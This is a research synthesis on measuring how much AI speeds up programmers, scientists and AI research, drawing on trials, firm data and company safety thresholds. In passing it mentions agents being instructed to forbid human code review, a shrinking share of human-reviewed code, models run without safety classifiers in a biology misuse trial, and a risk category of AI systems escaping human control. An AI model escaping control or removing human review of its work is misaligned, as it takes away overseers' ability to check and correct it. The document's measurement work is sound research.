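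Deng's example of a day split between coding and meetings uses the share of time spent on each with AI. If coding had filled half of the day before AI, the same fourfold gain in coding speed would have cut the time for the old workload by a factor of only 1.6.

As in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, the value uplift should lie between these two figures. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that this holds in general under certain assumptions. With AI, the researcher could do 1.37 times as much of everything they did before, so if they choose a different mix of work, it must be worth at least 1.37 times as much as the old one. Without AI, they could have completed 1/3.7 of the new mix in the same time. They chose the old mix, so the new one can't be worth more than 3.7 times as much.

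The proof assumes that value grows in proportion to the amount of work and that people choose their tasks well, knowing how much AI helps with each. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption. METR acknowledges that value uplift could fall outside these limits if people misjudge AI or choose tasks for other reasons, such as practice with a new tool.

The increase in value lies between these limits and depends on how useful extra code is without more of everything else. In a standard economic model where spending 30% of one's time on coding remains the best choice, value rises by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2x. If the code is of little use without more ideas and experiments, the factor is closer to 1.37x.

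Time saved and value differ most on what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Examples include Becker's side projects and the personal apps that either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't specify which) started building once Claude Opus 4.5 had cut the time required from months to minutes. A hundredfold time saving on such a task is almost no evidence of a large gain in value.

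### Code written and software released

Company records can show whether extra code leads to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed data on 718 firms from the analytics platform Jellyfish. They compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of stable differences between firms. Its estimates can still be wrong if firms tend to adopt AI just as they start to grow for some other reason.

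After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. To measure finished output, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues and completed "epics" (whole projects or features) in Jira, a task-tracking program. Both rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. A real gain could have been hidden if issues had become larger, but the researchers found no sign of this.

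These figures average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used an agent, so they understate the effect on users. But this applies to both code and finished output, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar but larger gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

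| Outcome | Chen and Stratton: coding agents | Demirer and colleagues: autocomplete and agents combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.30x | 17.3x |
| Commits | 1.20x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.23x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | not measured | 1.5x |
| Finished output | no more than 1.12x (issues resolved) | 1.3x (software releases) |

The GitHub figures are probably larger because they cover individual adopters instead of whole firms. The effects were also greatest for less active developers, whose small output is easier to multiply. Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies use only internally. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

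A third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

AI accounts for only part of this increase. After removing changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.46x at April's level of use. The average gain over all months of AI use was 22%, but it fell to 14% and 18% with two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI. Neither lower figure is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

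The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues consider this evidence against developers gaming the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, though it doesn't show how much the extra code was worth.

AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones. This statistically significant difference supports the idea that AI helps less with mature code. METR's repeat trial was inconclusive on this question. The newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of that technology from the effect of project age.

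### The review bottleneck

All three studies cite the human work that follows writing code as a reason for the limited gains. Code review is the clearest example. At the company with the target, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The effect of such a bottleneck depends on who can review the code. Suppose a team has 80 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review. It can complete 20 changes a week. AI then cuts the writing to one hour, but the code is less familiar, so review takes 1.2 hours. If everyone can review, the team can complete 36 changes a week. If only the senior developers can review, and they have 20 hours for it, the team can complete fewer than 17, down from 20 before it had AI.

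A team in this position can review less carefully, leave more of the reviewing to AI, or both. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and a coarse check showed no surge in bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these measures would miss defects that take months to appear and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Some of the company's gain may therefore be lost later to fixing these problems.

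Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. They conclude that this review bottleneck is why finished output did not rise as much as the amount of code.

Similar changes may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared in an analysis that weighted the data by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific contributors.

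Some developers want to remove the bottleneck by ending human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review. If AI review becomes reliable enough, finished output could catch up with code output. The data from the 718 firms end in March 2026 and the single company's data end in April, so neither shows whether this has started to happen with later models.

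### Eight times as much merged code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that coding agents were probably as useful as making every Anthropic researcher work more than twice as fast at everything.

Kwa starts with the standard economic model that gave a value uplift of 2x in the earlier example. Research output, Y, depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work:

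Y = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI speeds up only coding. In this model researchers continue to split their time equally, so the amount of other work stays the same while code grows by a factor M of 8. The uplift U is then:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83x

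One might object that eight times as much code is of little use without more ideas and experiments. Kwa therefore also uses a more general model with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The model above has an elasticity of 1. If researchers divide their time in the best way, uplift depends on the speed multiplier for coding, g:

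U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

The growth in code is the gain in coding speed multiplied by the change in time spent coding. Substituting the best division of time gives:

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Since M is 8, one can choose a value for σ, solve the two equations for g and find the uplift.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed multiplier (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
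|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could produce eight times as much code. That frees up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. The cancellation is almost exact when M is close to e², about 7.4, which explains the title.

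The result is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. In Kwa's simplest formula, uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share, so it exceeds 2x only if the share was more than a third. At 30%, uplift would be 1.87x. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it at 50% throughout.

The argument also requires each line of new code to be as useful as a line of the old. If half of the new code adds nothing, M falls to 4 and uplift to exactly 2x. AI-written code is often wordier, and Kwa calculates from METR's 2025 trial that developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. This estimate covers only ten developers and has a wide interval, from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 lowers the uplift to 2.1x. In a more cautious version of the model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the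 uplift is between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI style can't account for most of the later increase. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't show that the additional code was worth writing. Kwa lists examples of barely useful code at METR, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks.

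METR's Nate Rush thinks that a 2x uplift is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real growth in code would then be closer to 2.5x, which would give an uplift of about 1.6x.

The GitHub study partly supports Rush's position, since 17 times as many lines of code led to only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage of production. With that value in Kwa's model, uplift would still be about 2.5x, but coding would have to be about 270 times faster and take less than 2% of researchers' time. Kwa considers these figures implausible and concludes that the elasticity must be at least 0.5. One could equally conclude that much of the extra code isn't useful, or that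 researchers write more of it than is best for their research. The GitHub estimate is for software production, though, and research may differ.

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. A 1.3x gain in other work would raise his simple estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x. But Anthropic's figure averages over everyone who contributes code, and the increase may be smaller among researchers than among people who build products. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. The eightfold increase is good evidence of a substantial uplift. Whether the uplift exceeds 2x depends on how researchers divided their time before AI and how much of the new code is useful, and Anthropic hasn't published either figure.

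Researcher uplift is also larger than the resulting acceleration of AI research, because the research needs computing power as well as people. Using a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83x would speed up AI research and development by about 1.77x.

### Different measures of productivity

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An agent can save a developer most of the time on a task while the firm's finished output barely rises.

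The wider literature has the same problem. Wittig and Mailach found 187 measures in only 45 papers. Even measures of time are hard to compare, because some researchers recorded how long a task took, some asked people whether they felt faster, and others measured the time until a colleague approved a change or until it became part of the project. Wittig and Mailach conclude that one can usually compare only the direction of such results, not their size, so they did not calculate an average effect.

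Results based on people's perceptions were positive more often (71%) than results based on objective measures (55%). The two kinds of result often came from different studies, so the gap doesn't measure how much any given person exaggerates.

Researchers could learn more by using several methods on the same people. The only study METR knew of that had compared a survey with a field experiment in this way was its own 2025 trial. Deng proposes a similar test for transcripts, which would check whether an AI judge's estimates of time savings predict the uplift measured in a randomized trial.

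## Trials of scientific and AI research

Researchers write code, but they also choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results. There is less randomized evidence on research than on programming. METR has compared two AI models on one engineering task from AI research, and a laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps novices with practical biology. Much of the recent evidence on working scientists comes from surveys and usage records.

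### The fixed-task pilot

In a November 2026 pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR, participants all had to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on additional data. People randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those assigned Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8x.

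METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its research posts and doesn't necessarily reflect the whole organization's views. The pilot was mainly meant to try out a method, so the 1.8x figure is best read as a first estimate.

The figure compares the time needed to reach the same result, not how much faster the finished scripts ran. In the made-up example below, the script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and the last row matches the pilot's times.

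| Target running time | Hours of work with older model | Hours of work with newer model | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1x |
| 40 minutes | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4x |
| 30 minutes | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.8x |

Suppose the people with the newer model get the running time down to 28 minutes by the end of the eight hours. Their final script takes only 7% less time to run than the other group's, even though they reached the 30-minute mark in just over half the time. The multiplier also depends on the target. In this example it starts low because everyone has to read the script and find the slow parts, whichever model they have.

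A plateau can inflate the multiplier. Suppose people with the older model reach 31 minutes after five hours and 30 minutes after eight, while people with the newer model reach 31 minutes after 4.2 hours and 30 minutes after 4.4. The speed-up is 1.8x for a target of 30 minutes but 1.2x for a target of 31, so the whole curve of progress over the eight hours is more informative than any single point on it.

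METR's timings also counted only active human work, which can be much shorter than the time from start to finish. Someone might spend ten minutes writing instructions and then leave an agent to run tests for two hours. A model that needs less supervision can therefore save a lot of active time even if the results arrive no sooner. Active time is a sensible measure of the labour a model saves but a poorer guide to how soon a research project will finish.

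### No one has to give up AI

The pilot avoids the problem that spoiled METR's repeat trial, in which many developers didn't want to work without AI. Both groups in the pilot had a capable model, so participants had much less reason to refuse. METR also set the task, so participants couldn't leave out the tasks on which AI would help most. The short duration fits METR's February plan for shorter, more intensive experiments, in which it expected people to follow the rules more closely.

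Some selection bias could remain. Participants assigned the older model may also be disappointed and make less effort, or may have forgotten how to work around its weaknesses. But they give up much less by using an older model for eight hours than by working without any model for weeks.

The price of this design is that it can't measure the total uplift from AI. Let T be the number of hours that similar people would need, without AI, to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight. Then:

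total speed multiplier for the newer model = T ÷ 4.4

The pilot gives the time people needed with the newer model, 4.4 hours, but not T, the time they would need without AI. If T is 40 hours, the newer model makes people about nine times as fast as they would be without AI. If T is eight hours, the older model did not help, and the newer one makes them 1.8 times as fast. If T is six hours, the older model slowed them down, and the newer one makes them about 1.4 times as fast. METR would have measured the same 1.8x speedup from the older model to the newer one in all three cases. There may also be no T, if some people could never reach that result without AI.

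Assigning people to models instead of assigning tasks has a statistical cost as well. Differences in ability don't cancel as they largely did in METR's 2025 trial, because nobody can usefully optimize the same script twice. The uncertainty then depends heavily on the number of participants:

standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation of their speeds on a logarithmic scale. Suppose s is 0.5, so that a fairly quick participant is about 1.65 times as fast as a typical one. With ten people in each group, the 95% interval around an estimate of 1.8x would run from about 1.2x to 2.8x, and with 40 it would run from about 1.4x to 2.2x. Halving the error on the logarithmic scale requires four times as many participants, each a skilled person who spends a day on the trial.

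Letting the AI work on the script alone would also help with interpreting a result like METR's. If Fable 5 got just as far by itself, the participants added nothing, and the trial measured automation more than uplift. If it got stuck early, the participants' judgment mattered, and the speed-up came from the person and the AI together. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, argues that forecasters need to know how an AI's abilities relate to those of a person working with it, and proposes four kinds of cheap uplift study with such teams.

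### A task with a clear score

The running time of a script is easy to check. A person or an agent can make a change, run the script and keep the change if the script runs faster. Much research lacks this kind of feedback, and a researcher may not learn for months whether a question was worth asking.

AI models seem to be weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes an update to METR's time-horizon measurements. These rate a model by how long people need to do the tasks it can complete. In November, METR added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

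One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. The advantage of a newer model may therefore be larger on METR's script than on most of a researcher's work. The November tests don't prove this, because they measured what models do by themselves, and a model whose own designs are useless might still help a person improve theirs.

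If the 1.8x advantage applied only to such tasks, and they took up 30% of a researcher's time with the older model, the advantage across the whole workload would be about 1.15x.

A US export-control order created an accidental experiment on June 12, 2026, when it cut off access to Fable 5. For about two and a half weeks, developers who had used it in Claude Code had to go back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the rate at which these developers merged code barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 brought no reliable increase either, whereas starting to use a coding agent raised the number of merged pull requests much more.

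The developers did not choose when they lost Fable 5, so this comparison is less open to selection effects than most observational studies. But it doesn't contradict the pilot, because a newer model could well be 1.8 times as fast on a suitable task and still have no visible effect on a team's merged work. The developers fell back on Opus 4.8, which is more recent than the Opus 4.6 that METR used, so the gap between the models was probably smaller. During the two and a half weeks, many developers would also have been merging work begun before the cut-off, and the review bottleneck could have kept the number of merges steady.

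### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The research organization Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI could help novices acquire practical skills that someone might misuse. Half of the participants were asked to work without AI, and they largely complied.

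All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only ordinary internet resources, such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so that the researchers could measure what the models could contribute.

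Participants then worked alone on five practical tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions. Assessors judged each task without knowing the participant's group. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks that together model a demanding laboratory procedure.

Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

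The trial was large for its field, but this comparison included only nine successes. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. Participants who used it had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps follow one another. A participant who gets far into a task counts toward every step up to that point, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps.

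The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the results were in, but it seems fair to conclude that a modest benefit is more likely than not and a very large one is unlikely.

On one task, statistical significance depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold). But attendance came after random assignment, and people who are doing badly may be more likely to stay away. Hong and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the first comparison, which counted anyone who dropped out as a failure. They also tested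 only for a benefit from AI. Testing for harm as well would roughly double the p-values.

### Why this control group held

In the laboratory trial, 12 people in the internet group, which worked without AI, and 13 in the AI group missed too many sessions or left early, so working without AI did not make people more likely to drop out. The same kind of comparison had failed in METR's repeat trial with programmers, where some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it.

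Researchers had much tighter control in the laboratory. They gave participants laptops with AI models, email and messaging blocked. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The participants were also new to the work, so they did not have to give up a habit of using AI for it or neglect a backlog of their own during the study. That makes novices easier to study than the experts whose productivity matters for AI research.

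Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In METR's 2025 trial, developers had continued to believe that AI saved them time when it didn't. Failure may be easier to notice in a laboratory, where a wrong answer eventually leads to a failed experiment. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

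### Good answers and practical success

The result contrasts sharply with those of tests in which models only answer questions in writing. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's result surprised most subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk.

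A high score on a written test differs from practical success in at least two ways. The test requires no manual skill, and it gives the model a clear question, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognize a bad answer. The AI users in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and AI helped them start sooner. But on a task that depended on exact technical details, the models often gave wrong answers, and the AI users chose correctly about as often as the internet group.

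Hong and colleagues note that earlier public studies mostly tested whether AI helped people find information or write plans, and that the few conducted in a laboratory had ten or fewer participants or covered a short period. One such laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), counts AI assistance as "real uplift" only if it raises an untrained person's skills until they can competently carry out a complex technical task.

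That standard differs from the one in METR's trials of programmers, who could already do the work. With novices, researchers measure whether AI makes a task possible, and with experts, how much sooner they finish it. A model could do very well by one standard and badly by the other, so the laboratory result is weak evidence of how AI affects professional biologists, and even weaker evidence of how it affects AI researchers. The lesson that a model's own test score can't replace a measurement of people using it still applies to both groups.

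### The cost and timing of a trial

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, because two of the leading written biology tests cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to develop, and models soon become too capable for such tests to be useful. People who could organize the work were scarcer than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, which included designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting the participants.

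Most of these costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is fairly easy once a trial is under way. A trial could therefore get around the main limitation of METR's pilot by comparing three groups, using no AI, an older model and a newer one. This would measure both the total uplift and the difference between the models, but it would only work where people are still willing to join the group without AI, as the novices were.

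Speed is a harder problem, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the eight-week trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes a separate programme of thorough trials, perhaps two a year, to show how far to trust the quick tests that developers run on each model. This plan assumes that a developer can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which Righetti notes is not true of releases that no one can reverse. METR's pilot, with eight hours of work per person, comes much closer to fitting a release schedule, although recruiting participants and preparing the task also take time.

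Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate how much a model can help people outside the trial. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images and this might have helped with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more did better, but they could examine this for only one task. Over several months, users may also learn to get more from a model, and other companies may build tools around it, but a trial of a newly finished model can't include either development. Righetti would therefore treat a trial as one of several pieces of evidence, and would have developers build and test safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them.

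Trials with experts are even harder to run than trials with novices. There are fewer experts to recruit, and success at original research is difficult to define, whereas novices can follow established procedures with known results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests that random assignment would probably even out the differences between experts in a trial of about 100.

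Whether 100 experts are enough depends on the outcome measured. If the trial measures speed and experts vary as much as in the earlier example, two groups of 50 would give a 95% interval from about 18% below the estimated multiplier to 22% above it, which is narrow enough to distinguish a 1.5x gain from no gain. But if the trial counts successes and only 6% of people succeed, each group would have about three successes, and the trial could miss even a large effect. A trial with few experts therefore needs an outcome that records degrees of progress, such as the running time in METR's pilot.

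### Surveys of working scientists

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

For someone who works 40 hours, this would mean doing about 47 hours' worth of work, a speed multiplier of about 1.2x. The technical workers in METR's May survey gave a median of 3x. Those people worked in different fields, and many write software, where AI helps most. They also answered a different question. To say how many hours they saved, people can think of particular jobs that went faster, but to say how much faster they work, they have to imagine their whole working life without AI. Even so, a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on either number.

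The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a considerable need to check AI's output, which resembles the review bottleneck among programmers. AI makes it easier to produce ideas, but someone still has to test them. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article about the same project, that AI is less help in the laboratory.

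In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI data to analyse more than half a million scientific ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for greater expertise. Such records show where people use AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it.

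In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so the group probably included few sceptics. Their agreement is also limited evidence of a future speedup, because forecasters expected one in METR's 2025 trial and the developers took longer with AI.

### The disavowed materials paper

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by an MIT doctoral student in economics, seemed for several months to have settled whether AI makes working scientists more productive. It described how a large US company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at its research laboratory, supposedly giving teams access in random order. The paper reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product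 prototypes, and that the best scientists gained far more than the weakest.

"Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" described a randomized trial of professional researchers doing their own work, with outcomes that extended from ideas to products, a combination that other evidence lacked. Newspapers covered the paper widely, and prominent economists praised it. Then a computer scientist with experience of materials research raised doubts about it with two of those economists, who took the matter to MIT. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of the review, citing student privacy.

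The paper's numbers should now carry no weight, even as a rough guide or an upper limit. Random assignment helps prevent misleading comparisons between groups, but it doesn't make up for data that no one else can examine. The paper described its design excellently, but readers had little else to go on.

Readers can check more of the evidence in some of the other trials. For example, Lijo could check METR's 2025 result because METR had released the data. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, so they had less freedom to look for a more striking result. Even with these practices, other researchers have to repeat the work with different people and tasks to learn whether a finding holds elsewhere, and METR's 1.8x is still based on one script.

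## Company thresholds for AI research acceleration

In the trials, researchers measured how much sooner people finished their work. AI companies' safety policies deal more with how fast AI itself improves. Several companies have set a capability threshold for this, a level of ability at which their policies require new safeguards or limits. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The public evidence came from benchmark trends, staff surveys and internal records.

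### How the companies define the threshold

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, paraphrases the threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

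OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. The table gives OpenAI's terms as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is 2x as fast, or the company expects it to be, plausibly because of AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | An early warning, with no automatic pause |
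| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, for example if a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Pace in 2024 | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
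| Google DeepMind | AI has already made progress substantially faster, for example 2x | Pace in 2020–2024 | Stricter security and a safety review |

OpenAI's "High" level is the only one of the four that describes help to individual researchers, so a randomized trial could test it most directly. The others depend mainly on the overall pace of progress, and experimenters can't randomly assign part of a company's progress to happen without AI.

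Google DeepMind's threshold applies once AI has sped up progress, while Anthropic's applies as soon as the company expects this to happen. Applying it earlier gives Anthropic more time to prepare but makes the decision depend on a forecast.

Anthropic has changed both the threshold and its consequences. Under the versions in force during 2025, the company would meet the threshold if one year brought twice the average annual progress between 2018 and 2024. The current baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double. If average progress was 10 points a year on some scale and the fastest sustained rate was 14, the threshold would rise from 20 points a year to 28.

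GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that automatic pause in February. It relies instead on public risk reports, external review of those reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists three more versions by the end of May, and version 3.4 followed six weeks later.

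Developers of open-weight models had published less on the subject. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no comparable framework by the end of 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases open-weight models, listed uncontrolled autonomous AI research among the risks it tests for, but that category covers AI systems escaping human control, regardless of how fast AI research progresses. Any of these developers may have adopted a threshold since.

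### From a faster researcher to faster progress

If AI makes every researcher at a company twice as fast, the company's models won't improve twice as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the company needs much more of it to train each new model. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose testing an idea takes four days of human work, followed by a six-day experiment. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the cycle takes 6.4 days instead of ten, a speedup of 1.56x. Even if the human work took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67x.

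Cotra uses a simple model to work out how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. AI capabilities in this model depend on effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency of the algorithms × computing power used for training

Researchers improve the first factor by finding algorithms that get the same result with less computing. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each has contributed half of past growth, or one unit a year out of two. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to four units requires three units from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of past growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

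Researchers' labour is in turn only one of the inputs to better algorithms, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally:

rate of algorithmic improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If researchers become U times as fast and have no more computing power for experiments, algorithms improve √U times as fast. Combined with the assumption that algorithms contributed half of past growth, this gives:

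overall pace = (√U + 1) ÷ 2

| Researchers' speed multiplier (U) | Algorithms improve | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37x | 1.17x as fast | 1.09x as fast |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x | 3.46x | 2.23x |

The first row continues the earlier example of a researcher who spends 30% of their time coding and whose coding AI makes ten times faster. If every researcher gained as much, the company's overall progress would speed up by 9%. Doubling overall progress would require researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's own range is 4x to 9x, because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

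The square root is the most questionable part of this calculation. It assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. In the six-day experiment example they can't, so making them ten times as fast speeds up the cycle by only 1.56x, compared with the 3.16x that the square root would give. There is little evidence on which figure is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied spending by four AI developers and found that researchers could readily substitute for computing power in one analysis but hardly at all in another.

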